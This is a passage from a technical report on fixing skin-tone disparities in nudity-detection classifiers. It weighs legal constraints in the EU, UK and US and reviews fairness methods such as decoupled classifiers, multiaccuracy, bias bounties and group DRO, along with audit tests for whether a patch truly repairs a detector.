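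The article doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, and its exception comes with safeguards. According to Orrick, an organisation must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data, and it must also pseudonymise the data, control access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. These conditions suit an audit or a training set, which the operator can delete when the work is done, better than a gate, which keeps estimating the skin tone of people in users' pictures for as long as it runs. The operator would also have to explain why a patch without such a gate wouldn't be enough.

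The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, although it exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets. It lists other biometric sorting by sensitive traits as high-risk, and according to Orrick, the obligations on listed systems start on 2 December 2027. A gate that measures skin tone only to select a classifier isn't meant to infer race. That is the best reason to think the ban doesn't apply, but an operator would be relying on a fine distinction between measuring skin tone and inferring race.

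The data protection rules may also change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for a separate "data omnibus", which was not yet law and would make more personal data available for AI training.

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, race includes colour. A service that treats someone less favourably because of colour discriminates directly, and a good purpose is generally no defence. In the worked example, the patch raises the group's false alarms from 1% to 2.6%, so a darker-skinned person who loses a harmless picture might have a claim. Leaving the detector alone is also risky, because a rule that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a disadvantage can be indirect discrimination, unless the operator can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

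The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on racial or ethnic origin to monitor equality of treatment, but this permission excludes measures or decisions about a particular person. An audit by skin tone could fit within it, but a gate that decides how to screen someone's photograph probably couldn't. The gate would need another legal basis if its readings count as data on race.

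American law depends more on who runs the filter. Government bodies must meet a very strict test before they can treat people differently by race, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions under that test. A public school that put a skin tone gate on its pupils' devices could face the same test. Private companies are subject to a federal ban on racial discrimination in contracts and to state laws such as California's Unruh Act, which covers race and colour in business services. The closest statutory parallel to separate thresholds is a 1991 federal ban on adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or colour. The ban doesn't apply to nudity filters, but it shows that lawmakers have objected to this technique even when its purpose was to help a disadvantaged group.

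An operator can avoid most of these questions by training the patch with extra images of darker-skinned people and running it on every picture. The system then treats all users alike, but it raises more false alarms. In the earlier example, 9,000 of every 10,000 images come from outside the group. A patch that newly flags 2% of everyone's safe images adds 178 false alarms for people outside the group. With the gate, even a patch with three times that rate on outsiders adds only 27. Opening the gate for dim photographs is a middle option, though a court might still ask whether dim light was a stand-in for dark skin.

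### What operators have documented

Combining models is well documented in nudity detection. *On-Device Content Moderation* (2021) describes a phone filter that combines an object detector for unsafe body parts with a classifier for nude and semi-nude pictures. The filter had 88% recall and 95% precision on the team's own test set, and an average false positive rate of 0.2% on public collections of safe images. Kim and colleagues' filter has been used in a public service that has produced more than 2 million images.

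Yelp, the business review site, describes a staged system for the hundreds of thousands of photographs it receives each day. In the first stage, two models look for inappropriate content and for people. Yelp added the people detector to raise recall, because much of the inappropriate content involves people. Pictures that the first stage passes as safe never reach the second, which Yelp tuned for precision. The second stage assigns labels and considers context, so a lingerie photograph is acceptable on a lingerie shop's page but not on a restaurant's. The system hides flagged pictures until moderators have reviewed them.

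In Panchal and colleagues' test on 1,054 images from *UnsafeBench*, the second stage reduced errors only slightly. False alarms fell from 133 to 123 and misses from 75 to 73, judging by the accuracy figures for the latter, while the time per image rose from 12 to 120 milliseconds. The company was testing its own product, so it had no reason to understate the gain.

The closest published arrangement to a patch is in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nude images on the forum 4chan. The researchers used one detector to find sexual images and a second to separate AI-generated images from real ones. The second detector classified some generated nudes as real, so they built a third for that type of image and ran it only on images the second had classified as real. This corrects a known weakness without retraining, but the weakness involves a type of image, not a group of people.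 The third detector also can't recover sexual images that the first one missed. Panchal and colleagues found that the first detector missed more than 59% of the unsafe images in their own test, although its miss rate on 4chan images may differ.

OpenAI's model card for its child abuse classifier likewise lists additional internal signals for severe subcategories, which is specialisation by content. No company or research team appears to have published a first-hand account of a nudity detector with a patch for a demographic group. Some operators may have built one privately, as Panchal and colleagues note that large commercial pipelines are usually proprietary and undocumented. But nothing published shows that the practice is common or gives error rates before and after such a patch.

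## Separate models or one better model: what fairness research found

No published study has tested a nudity detector patched for a particular group, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Researchers have trained a separate classifier for each group, corrected a model's errors without changing the model itself, and retrained models to do better on the group where they performed worst. Their experiments used faces, medical images and census records. An operator could apply the same methods to a nudity detector, but the results below don't show how well they would work.

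### A classifier for each group

One classifier can fail a group when the same feature means different things in different groups. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, give the extreme example of a feature that indicates "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, can't classify more than half of both groups correctly, even if group membership is one of its inputs. Two separate classifiers would make no errors. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, sharing one linear classifier lowers accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

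That worst case matters most for detectors that put a simple classifier on top of another network's representation. A large network can learn different rules for different groups by itself if the image reveals the group.

Their algorithm for training separate ("decoupled") classifiers has three steps:

1. Split the training examples by group.
2. Train several classifiers for each group that differ in how many examples they flag.
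3. Try every combination of one classifier per group, and keep the one with the lowest joint loss. The joint loss is a number that the operator defines from the groups' results, and it can include a penalty for gaps between them.

The algorithm finds the lowest possible joint loss on the training data under two conditions. The training method must find the most accurate classifier for each number of flags, and the joint loss must never fall when a group's errors increase but its number of flags stays the same. The operator must also know everyone's group, in training and in use.

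Separate classifiers each learn from fewer examples, which is a problem for small groups. The 2017 version of *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* lets a group's classifier also learn from everyone else's examples, at a reduced weight θ. If a group has 500 images and the others have 9,500, a θ of 0.05 gives the others a combined weight of 475, slightly less than the group's own. In tests on dozens of datasets that used an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as the group, a shared classifier beat fully separate ones on some datasets, and including other groups' examples at a reduced weight often helped.

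The same paper reports a small experiment in recognising suits in images. The data had 462 pictures of men in suits but only 44 of women in suits. Separate classifiers for men and women were no more accurate than a single classifier using the same ready-made image features, as both approaches were right 94.5% of the time. One of the women the single classifier ranked highest wore a tuxedo, which suggests that it was detecting men's suits, but the researchers present this as an anecdote.

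### Letting each group prefer its own model

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, set two conditions for using separate classifiers. Write R_z(h) for the error rate of classifier h on group z, h_z for the group's own classifier and h₀ for one trained on everybody. Then for every group z and every other group z′:

- R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀), so no group would do better with the shared classifier ("rationality");
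- R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′), so no group would do better with another group's classifier ("envy-freeness").

The second condition suggests testing a patch model on lighter-skinned people. If it also works better than the base detector for them, there is no reason to reserve it for darker-skinned people.

The procedure splits people by one attribute at a time, such as sex or age, and trains a classifier for each resulting group. It then tests the result on held-out data and discards any arrangement that shows a statistically significant violation. On five datasets covering medicine, income and criminal justice, the procedure left no detectable violations. Training a separate logistic regression for every group left violations in three of the five.

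"No detectable violation" is weak evidence for a small group. Two groups with a classifier each require four tests, so at the study's 10% significance level, corrected for the number of tests, a violation needs a p-value below 2.5%. If a patch makes five new errors on a group's 100 test images and fixes none, the p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, so the patch passes. Ustun and colleagues mention the opposite rule, which adopts separate classifiers only if there is evidence that they help. That rule is safer for a patch because the operator can otherwise keep the base detector.

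### Correcting a model from outside

Both of these methods need group labels. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed one that works without them, using only the base model's scores and a fairly small set of examples labelled with the correct answer. A simple second model, the auditor, learns to predict where the scores are too high or too low, and the operator uses its predictions to adjust the scores.

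Let f(x) be the score of image x, and let y(x) be 1 if the image is nude and 0 if it is safe. The model is multiaccurate if

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

for every test c in a chosen collection, where E is the average over all images and α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for a group's images and 0 for all others, the condition limits how much the scores overstate nudity in that group. Using −c as well limits how much they understate it.

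The tolerance α has to be very small to protect a small group. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the images, 20% of its images are nude, and its average score is 0.15. Its scores are too low by 0.05 on average, but because the group is only a tenth of the images, the left side is 0.005, and the detector passes with α = 0.01.

In each round, the auditor produces an estimate h(x) of the error, and the operator updates the scores by

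f_new(x) ∝ exp(−η · h(x)) · f(x),

where η sets the size of the step. This amounts to subtracting η · h(x) from the log-odds, so it is a learned correction of the kind a patch can supply. If a nude image scores 0.35 and the auditor estimates an error of −0.8, a step with η = 1 raises the score to 0.55. False alarms and misses can cancel out in a group's average, so the method also audits the images that the base model flagged and those it didn't flag separately.

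Kim, Ghorbani and Zou prove that the process stops after a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to 1/α². The proof assumes that the labelled examples represent the people on whom the model will be used, and that the auditor can learn the pattern in the errors. They also prove a "do-no-harm" bound. For any group the auditor checks,

error afterwards ≤ 3 × error before + 4β,

where β is at least α divided by the group's share of the population. This is a loose limit. With β at 1%, a group's error could rise from 0.7% to 6.1% without breaking it.

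They tested the method on a network that guesses gender from faces. One test used 6,880 photographs from a collection called LFW+a. The other used 415 of the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*, with another 855 for the audit. The auditor didn't know anyone's race or skin tone. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the network's last two layers on the audit images. These are the error rates:

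| Test | Group | Original | Corrected from outside | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| LFW+a | All women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a | All men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Portraits | Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Portraits | All men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Both repairs greatly reduced errors on women but increased errors on men. In the portrait test, the error rates for darker-skinned women correspond to 35 errors among 88 women originally, 11 after the outside correction and 6 after retraining. A difference of five errors is too small to establish that retraining is better. The researchers also found that the outside correction did better relative to retraining as the audit set shrank.

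The paper gives the corrected model an overall error rate of 4.1% on LFW+a, which doesn't match its other figures. Women were 21% of the test set and men 79%, so their error rates of 11.3% and 3.2% imply an overall rate of 4.9%. The overall rate was 5.4% for the original model and 3.8% for the retrained one. The correction therefore reduced overall error by about 0.5 percentage points rather than 1.3, while retraining reduced it by 1.6.

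This is good evidence that an outside correction using fewer than a thousand labelled images can reduce a large error on faces. It doesn't compare a patch with full retraining on new data, because the retrained network kept its earlier layers and learned only from the same small audit set.

Starting from the base model's scores also seems to help when data are scarce. In a test on income data, the researchers trained a new network for each of four groups, using only the 3,017 people in the audit set. Two of the groups had about 150 people each. The new networks had an overall error of 19.7%, compared with 19.3% for the unchanged base model and 14.7% for the corrected one.

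### Bias bounties

A bias bounty invites outsiders to find groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies pay people to report security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose that participants submit a repair along with the complaint. Each submission is a pair (g, h), where g identifies the group and h is a model that does better on it. If h passes a test on held-out data, the operator updates the current model f:

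f_new(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise.

This is the simplest kind of patch, with g as the gate. Later submissions go on top of earlier ones, so the system becomes a list of patches. Requiring a better model excludes groups on which nobody can improve performance, such as blurred photographs.

If the group makes up a share μ of all images and h lowers the group's average loss by Δ, the overall loss falls by μ × Δ. For example, cutting the error rate from 20% to 8% for a group with 5% of the images lowers the overall error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Because the loss can't go below zero, a model that starts with a 10% error rate can have at most 100 updates in its list if each one removes at least 0.1 percentage points.

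A new patch can undo an older one when groups overlap. For example, a patch for dim photographs would replace the patch for darker-skinned people in every dim photograph of a darker-skinned person. After each update, the algorithm therefore checks whether any earlier version did better on an earlier group. If so, it returns that group to the earlier version. This guarantees that a group's loss never exceeds its best previous level by more than ε/μ, where ε is the smallest overall improvement the test is meant to detect reliably.

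For small groups, that guarantee is weak or expensive. With ε = 0.01 and a group that supplies 5% of the images, the allowed increase is 20 percentage points. The number of held-out examples the proof requires is

n ≥ 65 · ln(2(U + 8/ε³)/δ) / ε³,

where U is the number of submissions and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The term 8/ε³ allows for the extra checks on earlier groups. For 1,000 submissions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1.3 billion. The formula covers the worst case, in which participants use the results of earlier submissions to design later ones. An operator testing one patch, fixed in advance, needs far fewer examples.

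The choice of loss matters even more for nudity detection, because nude images are rare. In the earlier group of 10,000 images, 100 of them nude, the base detector misses 40 nude images and wrongly flags 99 safe ones, for a total of 139 errors. A "patch" that never flags anything makes only 100 errors, so it would be accepted as an improvement in a bounty that weights all errors equally. The patched system that catches 16 more nude images but raises 158 more false alarms makes 281 errors, so it would be rejected. It counts as an improvement only if a miss is weighted at least ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The framework allows such weights, but the operator has to set them before the bounty opens.

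The experiments used American census data and began with a deliberately crude model, so large gains were to be expected. In one, researchers predicted whether people in New York had jobs, and added a decision tree for each of several demographic groups. For Black people, Native Americans and people of "some other race", a later version of the whole list was more accurate than the tree trained only on that group, so a group's own model is not always the best one for it. Submitting the models in two different orders gave almost the same overall error, but the final error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 percentage points.

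The researchers also ran a bounty with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams reduced the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 updates. The first two updates, a model for men and a model for women, produced almost all of the reduction, and the other 13 together removed only 0.3 percentage points. The classroom version did not prevent teams from tailoring their submissions to the held-out data, so the later gains may be partly illusory.

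Many teams found groups by searching the table column by column. Globus-Harris and colleagues say this would not work on the pixels of an image. Their method also can't repair a fault that the data don't show. If the held-out set has no nude images of dark-skinned people in dim light, no submission can demonstrate an improvement on such images.

Another problem with a public bounty for nudity detectors is that participants would be given nude images to work with. A data trust could avoid this by running the submitted models itself, which would also separate the judge from the vendor. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of existing programmes, describes concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results.

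### Changing the base model

The nearest real case of vendors fixing a skin tone disparity comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three companies then released new versions, which Raji and Buolamwini tested on the same parliamentary portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

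| Product | First audit | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not close the gap by making their products worse for everyone else. The second audit added Amazon and Kairos, which had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

These are much larger improvements than most fairness algorithms achieve in the laboratory, and they show that one general model can serve a neglected group well. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data, begun collecting more with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier, but the results don't show which change was responsible. The companies also knew which benchmark the auditors had used, so the new versions may do less well on other photographs. Nude images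 are also far harder to collect with consent than portraits of darker-skinned women.

If more images aren't available, the builder can give the existing ones more weight. When 5% of the nude training images show darker-skinned people, counting each of those images 19 times gives them the same total weight as the rest. The builder should weight nude and safe images separately, so that the model doesn't learn to treat skin tone as a sign of nudity. But weighting adds no new bodies, poses or rooms, and a large network may memorise the few images it has.

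Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2020. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise max_g L_g,

where L_g is the average loss for group g. In each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · L_g) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60. For a nudity detector, the groups should be combinations of skin tone and label, since a single "darker skin" group would mix misses with false alarms.

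Augmentation creates altered copies of the training images. *Model Patching* (Goel et al., 2020) uses the term "model patching" for a form of augmentation, not for attaching a patch model. An image generator learns to make pictures from one subgroup look as if they came from another, while keeping the feature that the classifier should recognise. The builder then trains the classifier to give the same answer for both versions. On three benchmarks, this reduced the worst subgroup's error by up to 33% compared with the best alternative tested. The paper gives darker skin in skin cancer data as an example of an underrepresented subgroup.

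The builder of a nudity detector could make lighter, darker and dimmer copies of each training image. This might remove a dependence on skin tone, but any traces the editing leaves would enter the training data. A darkened copy of a well-exposed photograph may also look different from one taken in a dim room.

The methods differ in what the operator must have:

| Method | Access to the base model | Group labels in training | Group needed in use |
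|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled classifiers | None, or its features | Yes | Yes |
| Multiaccuracy | Scores only | No | No |
| Bias bounty | Decisions only | Depends on the submission | Yes, as identified by g |
| Reweighting or group DRO | Full | Yes | No |
| *Model Patching* | Full | Yes | No |

Retraining with group labels thus avoids estimating users' skin tone. Some separate-model methods also try to avoid this. Cai, Khalili and Zhang's *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* (2025) proposes learning how to split people into groups while training classifiers for those groups, without demographic labels.

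### Both approaches on the same images

The most useful recent comparison is *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026). They used the same type of network on three collections of medical images and two of faces, and ran each experiment three times. The methods they compared included group DRO and one that kept an ordinary model's features but gave each group its own last layer. Their own method, FairSDE, trains the features to separate the groups, gives each group its own classifier, then uses validation data to choose, for each group, between that classifier and the ordinary model.

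The table gives the result for the worse-served group, then the better-served one. The face rows show accuracy in per cent, and the medical rows show AUC multiplied by 100. Most of the second figures come from adding the reported gap to the first, so they are approximate.

| Task and groups | Ordinary model | Separate last layers | Group DRO | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, by gender (CelebA) | 77.6 / 83.9 | 77.7 / 84.1 | 78.4 / 80.6 | 79.2 / 85.0 |
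| Gender, white and non-white people (UTKFace) | 80.0 / 83.9 | 80.5 / 82.6 | 81.6 / 84.5 | 82.8 / 86.1 |
| Skin lesions, by age (Ham10000) | 75.1 / 88.2 | 73.7 / 88.4 | 74.5 / 86.7 | 76.0 / 88.2 |
| Glaucoma, by gender (Harvard-GF) | 80.5 / 82.9 | 84.2 / 84.6 | 80.7 / 82.8 | 81.2 / 82.9 |

Separate last layers worked best on glaucoma, where the data had almost equal numbers of women and men. On skin lesions, they worsened results for the worse-served age group. Tan and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced groups, which fits the earlier finding that separate classifiers need enough data. Patches are usually meant for groups with few examples, so the lesion result is more worrying for anyone planning to build one on a detector's existing features.

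Group DRO also had mixed results, helping both groups on UTKFace and neither on skin lesions. FairSDE did at least as well as the ordinary model for both groups in all four rows, but some of the gains are under one point and could be chance, since the results come from three runs. FairSDE retrains the features with group labels, so someone with access only to a vendor's scores can't use it.

Choosing models on validation data doesn't always work either. In one glaucoma run, the selection rule kept the ordinary model for the worse-served group because it performed better on the validation set. On the test set, the group's own model was slightly better, with an AUC of 80.4 compared with 80.0. The researchers warn that selection may fail if the images the model is used on differ significantly from the validation images.

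### Levelling down

A gap also closes when the better-served group gets worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a nudity detector's recall is 90% for lighter-skinned people and 78% for darker-skinned people. Raising the threshold for lighter-skinned people until their recall falls to 78% closes the gap without protecting anyone better.

This happens in practice. In the hair task, group DRO reduced the gap from 6.3 to 2.2 points. The worse-served group gained about 0.8 points and the other lost about 3.4, so the gap narrowed mostly because of the loss. FSCL+, a method that tries to remove information about group membership from the features, reduced the gender gap on skin lesions from 2.8 to 0.75 points, but AUC fell for both groups, from 82.8 to 81.8 and from 85.5 to 82.5. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reports the same pattern for many fairness methods in image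 classification, including harm to the groups they were meant to help.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to the goal that builders set. If they demand equal results and otherwise maximise accuracy, the cheapest solution is often to add errors to the better-served group. Dwork and colleagues show this with the loss

(1 − λ)(L₁ + L₂) + λ|L₁ − L₂|,

where λ is the weight given to equality. Take error rates of 10% and 20%. With λ = 0.7, the loss is 0.16. If the first group's error rises to 20% as well, the loss falls to 0.12, so training would favour the change. Above λ = 0.5, making the better-served group worse always pays if nothing else changes.

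Equality can still be worth some loss of accuracy. Dwork and colleagues accept that in some settings people might prefer a lottery to any inequity, and Ustun and colleagues consider equal results appropriate in hiring and sentencing. The choice is less clear when filtering a training dataset. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly removed 10% of one group's safe images and 2% of everyone else's. Raising the second rate to 10% would restore the first group's share of the data, which has some value because a model learns from the mix of images. But it would also discard many safe images, so it makes sense only if nobody can lower the first rate.

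Group DRO's result on hair was a trade rather than pure levelling down. It helped the worse-served group a little, and someone who gives that group priority could accept the losses that came with it. On skin lesions, FSCL+ narrowed the gap without helping either group. A smaller gap alone is not a good enough reason to use it in a filter that protects children.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends setting minimum rates that every group must reach. An operator could require a recall of at least 90% for each skin tone group, limit false alarms, and require that no group do worse than before. Making the detector worse for one group does not help meet these rules. The rules may still leave a gap between groups, as Ustun and colleagues' method sometimes does. On their income data, the difference between the best- and worst-served groups grew by 1.9 points, although their tests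 showed no group worse off.

A rule against harm still allows an operator to withhold an improvement. In another FairSDE glaucoma run, one model had an AUC of 83.1 for the better-served group, but one of the selection rules kept the ordinary model, at 82.0, because that reduced the gap to 0.15 points. This qualified as fairness without harm because the group was no worse off than before. In a phone filter, the same choice would mean leaving a better detector switched off for some children so that the error rates matched.

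## Checking whether a patch repaired the detector or hid the fault

Suppose a nudity detector finds 90% of the nude images of lighter-skinned people and 65% of those of darker-skinned people. The operator adds a patch that raises recall for darker-skinned people to 85%, shrinking the gap from 25 percentage points to 5. This could be called a repair because the system now fails far fewer people, but the detector could also be described as just as faulty as before, with the patch covering the fault only in the conditions someone tested. Both descriptions can be true, and the operator can find out how far each one holds.

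### The case for judging only the decisions

A missed image hurts the person in it because nobody removed or blurred it. On this view, a system is repaired if its error rates are low and equal across groups, whatever its internal features look like.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. Some models were trained normally, and others with methods that alter the data or the training to make error rates more equal. They then took the most accurate model for each task and changed only its decisions, by giving each racial group its own threshold. At any given level of inequality in error rates, this matched or beat every other method they tried in accuracy.

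The result depends on the model having good scores. Cruz and Hardt cite an earlier proof that correcting decisions afterwards is nearly optimal if the model's scores are already nearly optimal. They think the scores of their census models probably are, and they did not test images. A detector that confuses dark skin with dark cloth in photographs that people can classify easily does not have nearly optimal scores. Unlike separate thresholds, a patch that processes the image itself can supply the information missing from those scores.

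So the argument from decisions is sound for a particular product if the error rates were measured on the kinds of people and pictures the product handles, the patch works on all of them, and nobody relies on the base detector without the patch.

### The case that the fault is still there

Critics of such fixes often cite *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how much closer it was to "he" than to "she", and had devised two ways to remove the difference. Gonen and Goldberg used software to sort the 1,000 words that had been most biased before the fixes into two clusters. The clusters still matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time after one fix, down from 99.9%, and 85.6% after the other, down from 100%. "Nurse"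 was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

A patch changes even less than debiasing word embeddings does, since it leaves the base detector's features as they were. But Gonen and Goldberg showed only that information about gender remained in the debiased embeddings, not that it affected a decision. Someone who cares only about decisions can accept their result and still ask who was harmed.

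In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks to read chest X-rays and tested whether their fairness carried over to X-rays from other hospitals. One network, trained on images from Stanford, wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often on Stanford images. On images from Boston, it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, networks that were fairer on familiar data tended to be less fair on new data.

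Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network that would stay fair in new settings. Choosing the network with the smallest gap between groups on familiar data worked less well than choosing one whose features contained little information about patients' age, sex or race. A network's features can therefore help predict how it will treat people in untested conditions, even if those features harm no one directly. But a nudity detector probably needs some information about skin colour to recognise skin, so an operator shouldn't try to remove all of it.

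The objection is strongest when conditions change, when the gate fails or when another product uses the base detector. If none of these happens, the fault in the base detector cannot affect anyone.

### Tests that tell the two cases apart

The table lists eight tests, each with the result to expect if the fault is gone and the result to expect if the patch only hides it. The numbers continue the example above.

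| Test | If the fault is gone | If the patch is covering it |
|---|---|---|
| Base detector alone | Gap of about 5 points | Gap of 25 points |
| Patch on every image, with no gate | Recall for darker skin barely changes | Recall for darker skin rises, because the gate was keeping images out |
| Intermediate skin tones | Recall changes little from one step to the next | Recall dips just before the gate's cut-off |
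| New lighting | Both groups lose about the same recall | The gap widens |
| Combinations of skin tone, gender and age | Every gap is small | Some groups still have a large gap |
| Generated images | The gap stays small | The gap grows back towards 25 points |
| After an update to the base | Both error rates stay level or improve | Misses or false alarms jump |
| Other products that use the base | Small gap in each | The old gap reappears |

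A patched system always fails the first test because the patch leaves the base detector unchanged. A retrained detector would pass, so the test is useful when a vendor announces a fix without explaining it. The next six tests show whether the patch protects this product's users, and the last test matters to everyone else who depends on the same base detector.

The operator should run the base model and the whole system on the same labelled images and report recall and the false positive rate for each, because closing a gap in one rate can open a gap in the other. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) reports a similar result for eight methods of removing bias from word embeddings. Every method improved the figure it was designed to improve, but seven made bias worse by the paper's own measure.

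**The gate.** In the example, the base detector misses 350 of 1,000 nude images of darker-skinned people. If the gate passes 80% of the group's images and the patch catches five in seven of the misses it receives, the patch adds 200 detections, raising recall to 85%. The next table shows the effect of changing the gate, assuming it is equally likely to pass easy and hard images.

| Share of the group's images that pass the gate | Recall | Gap with lighter skin |
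|---|---|---|
| 100% (no gate) | 90% | 0 points |
| 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| 40% | 75% | 15 points |
| 0% (base alone) | 65% | 25 points |

Removing the gate also sends lighter-skinned people's images to the patch, so the same run shows whether the operator should use it for everyone.

An outside auditor usually can't switch off a vendor's gate. If the auditor suspects that the gate relies on faces, cropping the heads out of the test images may stop it from activating the patch. If recall then falls much more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, that suggests a hidden patch, though the cause could also be that the base detector relies on faces more for one group.

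**Intermediate tones.** A patched system may work worst for people whose skin is slightly too light for the gate to apply the patch. Suppose the base detector's recall is 90% up to step 4 of the Monk scale, 82% at step 5, 74% at step 6, and 65% at step 7 and above, where the gate applies the patch. If the patch raises that 65% to 85%, people at step 6 now have the lowest recall. An auditor who merges steps 4 to 6, with equal numbers of images from each, will report 82% for the group, which hides the 74% at step 6.

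Testing a detector under new lighting can begin with a method Dooley and colleagues used on face detectors. They made 75 altered copies of each photograph, using 15 kinds of damage such as noise and blur at five strengths, and measured how far each detector's output moved from its output on the original. This needs no new labels, but it can't reveal mistakes the detector already makes on the originals. They also found that face detectors were less robust to damage in pictures of older people, so a gate that has to find a face first may fail more often for them.

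To see where a wider gap comes from, the auditor can use a breakdown that Yang and colleagues applied to hospitals:

new gap = old gap + recall lost by darker-skinned people − recall lost by lighter-skinned people.

If dim light lowers recall from 85% to 71% for darker-skinned people and from 90% to 86% for lighter-skinned people, the gap between them grows from 5 points to 15. Running the same images without the gate shows how much of the 14-point loss for darker-skinned people comes from the gate failing to activate the patch.

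Some classifiers did worse on generated images in *UnsafeBench*, so the auditor should also test the patched system on generated images and report those results separately from the results for photographs.

Improving the base detector can create a new fault if the old patch stays in place. Suppose the old base detector scored pictures of the darker-skinned group too low, so a patch adds 1 to the log-odds of every score in that group. A safe picture with a base score of 0.20 then gets 0.40, below the flagging threshold of 0.5. If the vendor corrects the base detector and it now gives the same picture 0.40, the patch raises the score to 0.64. The system then flags the picture, though the new base detector would have passed it.

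Retraining the patch after the update doesn't always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that improving one model can make a later model worse even after engineers retrain the later one, and found examples in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. To use the new output, the later model may need to learn a rule that is too complicated for it, or may need more training examples than it has. Too few examples is a real danger for a patch built from a few thousand nude images. An operator should therefore keep the old base version running until the new one has passed all the tests with the patch attached.

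A company may use the same detector to screen uploads and to filter training data for another product, but add the patch only to upload screening. If the training data contained 10,000 nude images of each group, the base detector alone would leave in 3,500 images of darker-skinned people and 1,000 of lighter-skinned people. With the patch, it would leave in 1,500 images of darker-skinned people.

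The company may not know who uses its detector. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Public nudity detectors such as NudeNet have many such users, and a patch that one platform adds to its own copy does not help them.

Some products reuse the base detector's features and train a new last layer. The evidence on whether they inherit its faults is mixed. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that a model's biases tend to survive further training, even on data without those biases. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that biases carry over, but that fairly small changes to the new training data could correct them, often with little loss in performance. Both findings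 can be right, because data that lack a bias may do less than data chosen to counteract it. The builder of each new product has to test it on both groups, and can use the test of frozen features to see whether the base still separates nude from non-nude images poorly for one group.

### A small average gap can hide a large one

The 5-point gap in the example is an average over everyone with darker skin. The next table divides the group's 1,000 nude images by gender and age. All the numbers are invented, and recall for lighter-skinned people is 90% in every row.

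| Darker-skinned people | Nude images | Found before the patch | Found after the patch | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 400 | 264 (66%) | 360 (90%) | 24 | 0 |
| Women 50 and over | 200 | 124 (62%) | 140 (70%) | 28 | 20 |
| Men under 50 | 300 | 198 (66%) | 264 (88%) | 24 | 2 |
| Men 50 and over | 100 | 64 (64%) | 86 (86%) | 26 | 4 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 850 (85%) | 25 | 5 |

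The patch closes the gap for younger women but barely helps older women, which could happen if most of its training images showed younger people. The average summarized the problem well before the patch, when every row was within three points of it, but it no longer reflects the results for older women.

Only a breakdown by skin tone, gender and age together would show the 20-point gap. A report that gives recall by skin tone alone would not show it, nor would one with separate breakdowns by skin tone, gender and age. Suppose lighter-skinned people appear in 90% of the nude images in the test, and the mix of gender and age is the same for both skin tones. Recall would then be 89.3% for women and 89.8% for men, and 88.5% for people aged 50 and over compared with 89.9% for younger people. The largest gap in the report would be the 5 points between skin tones.

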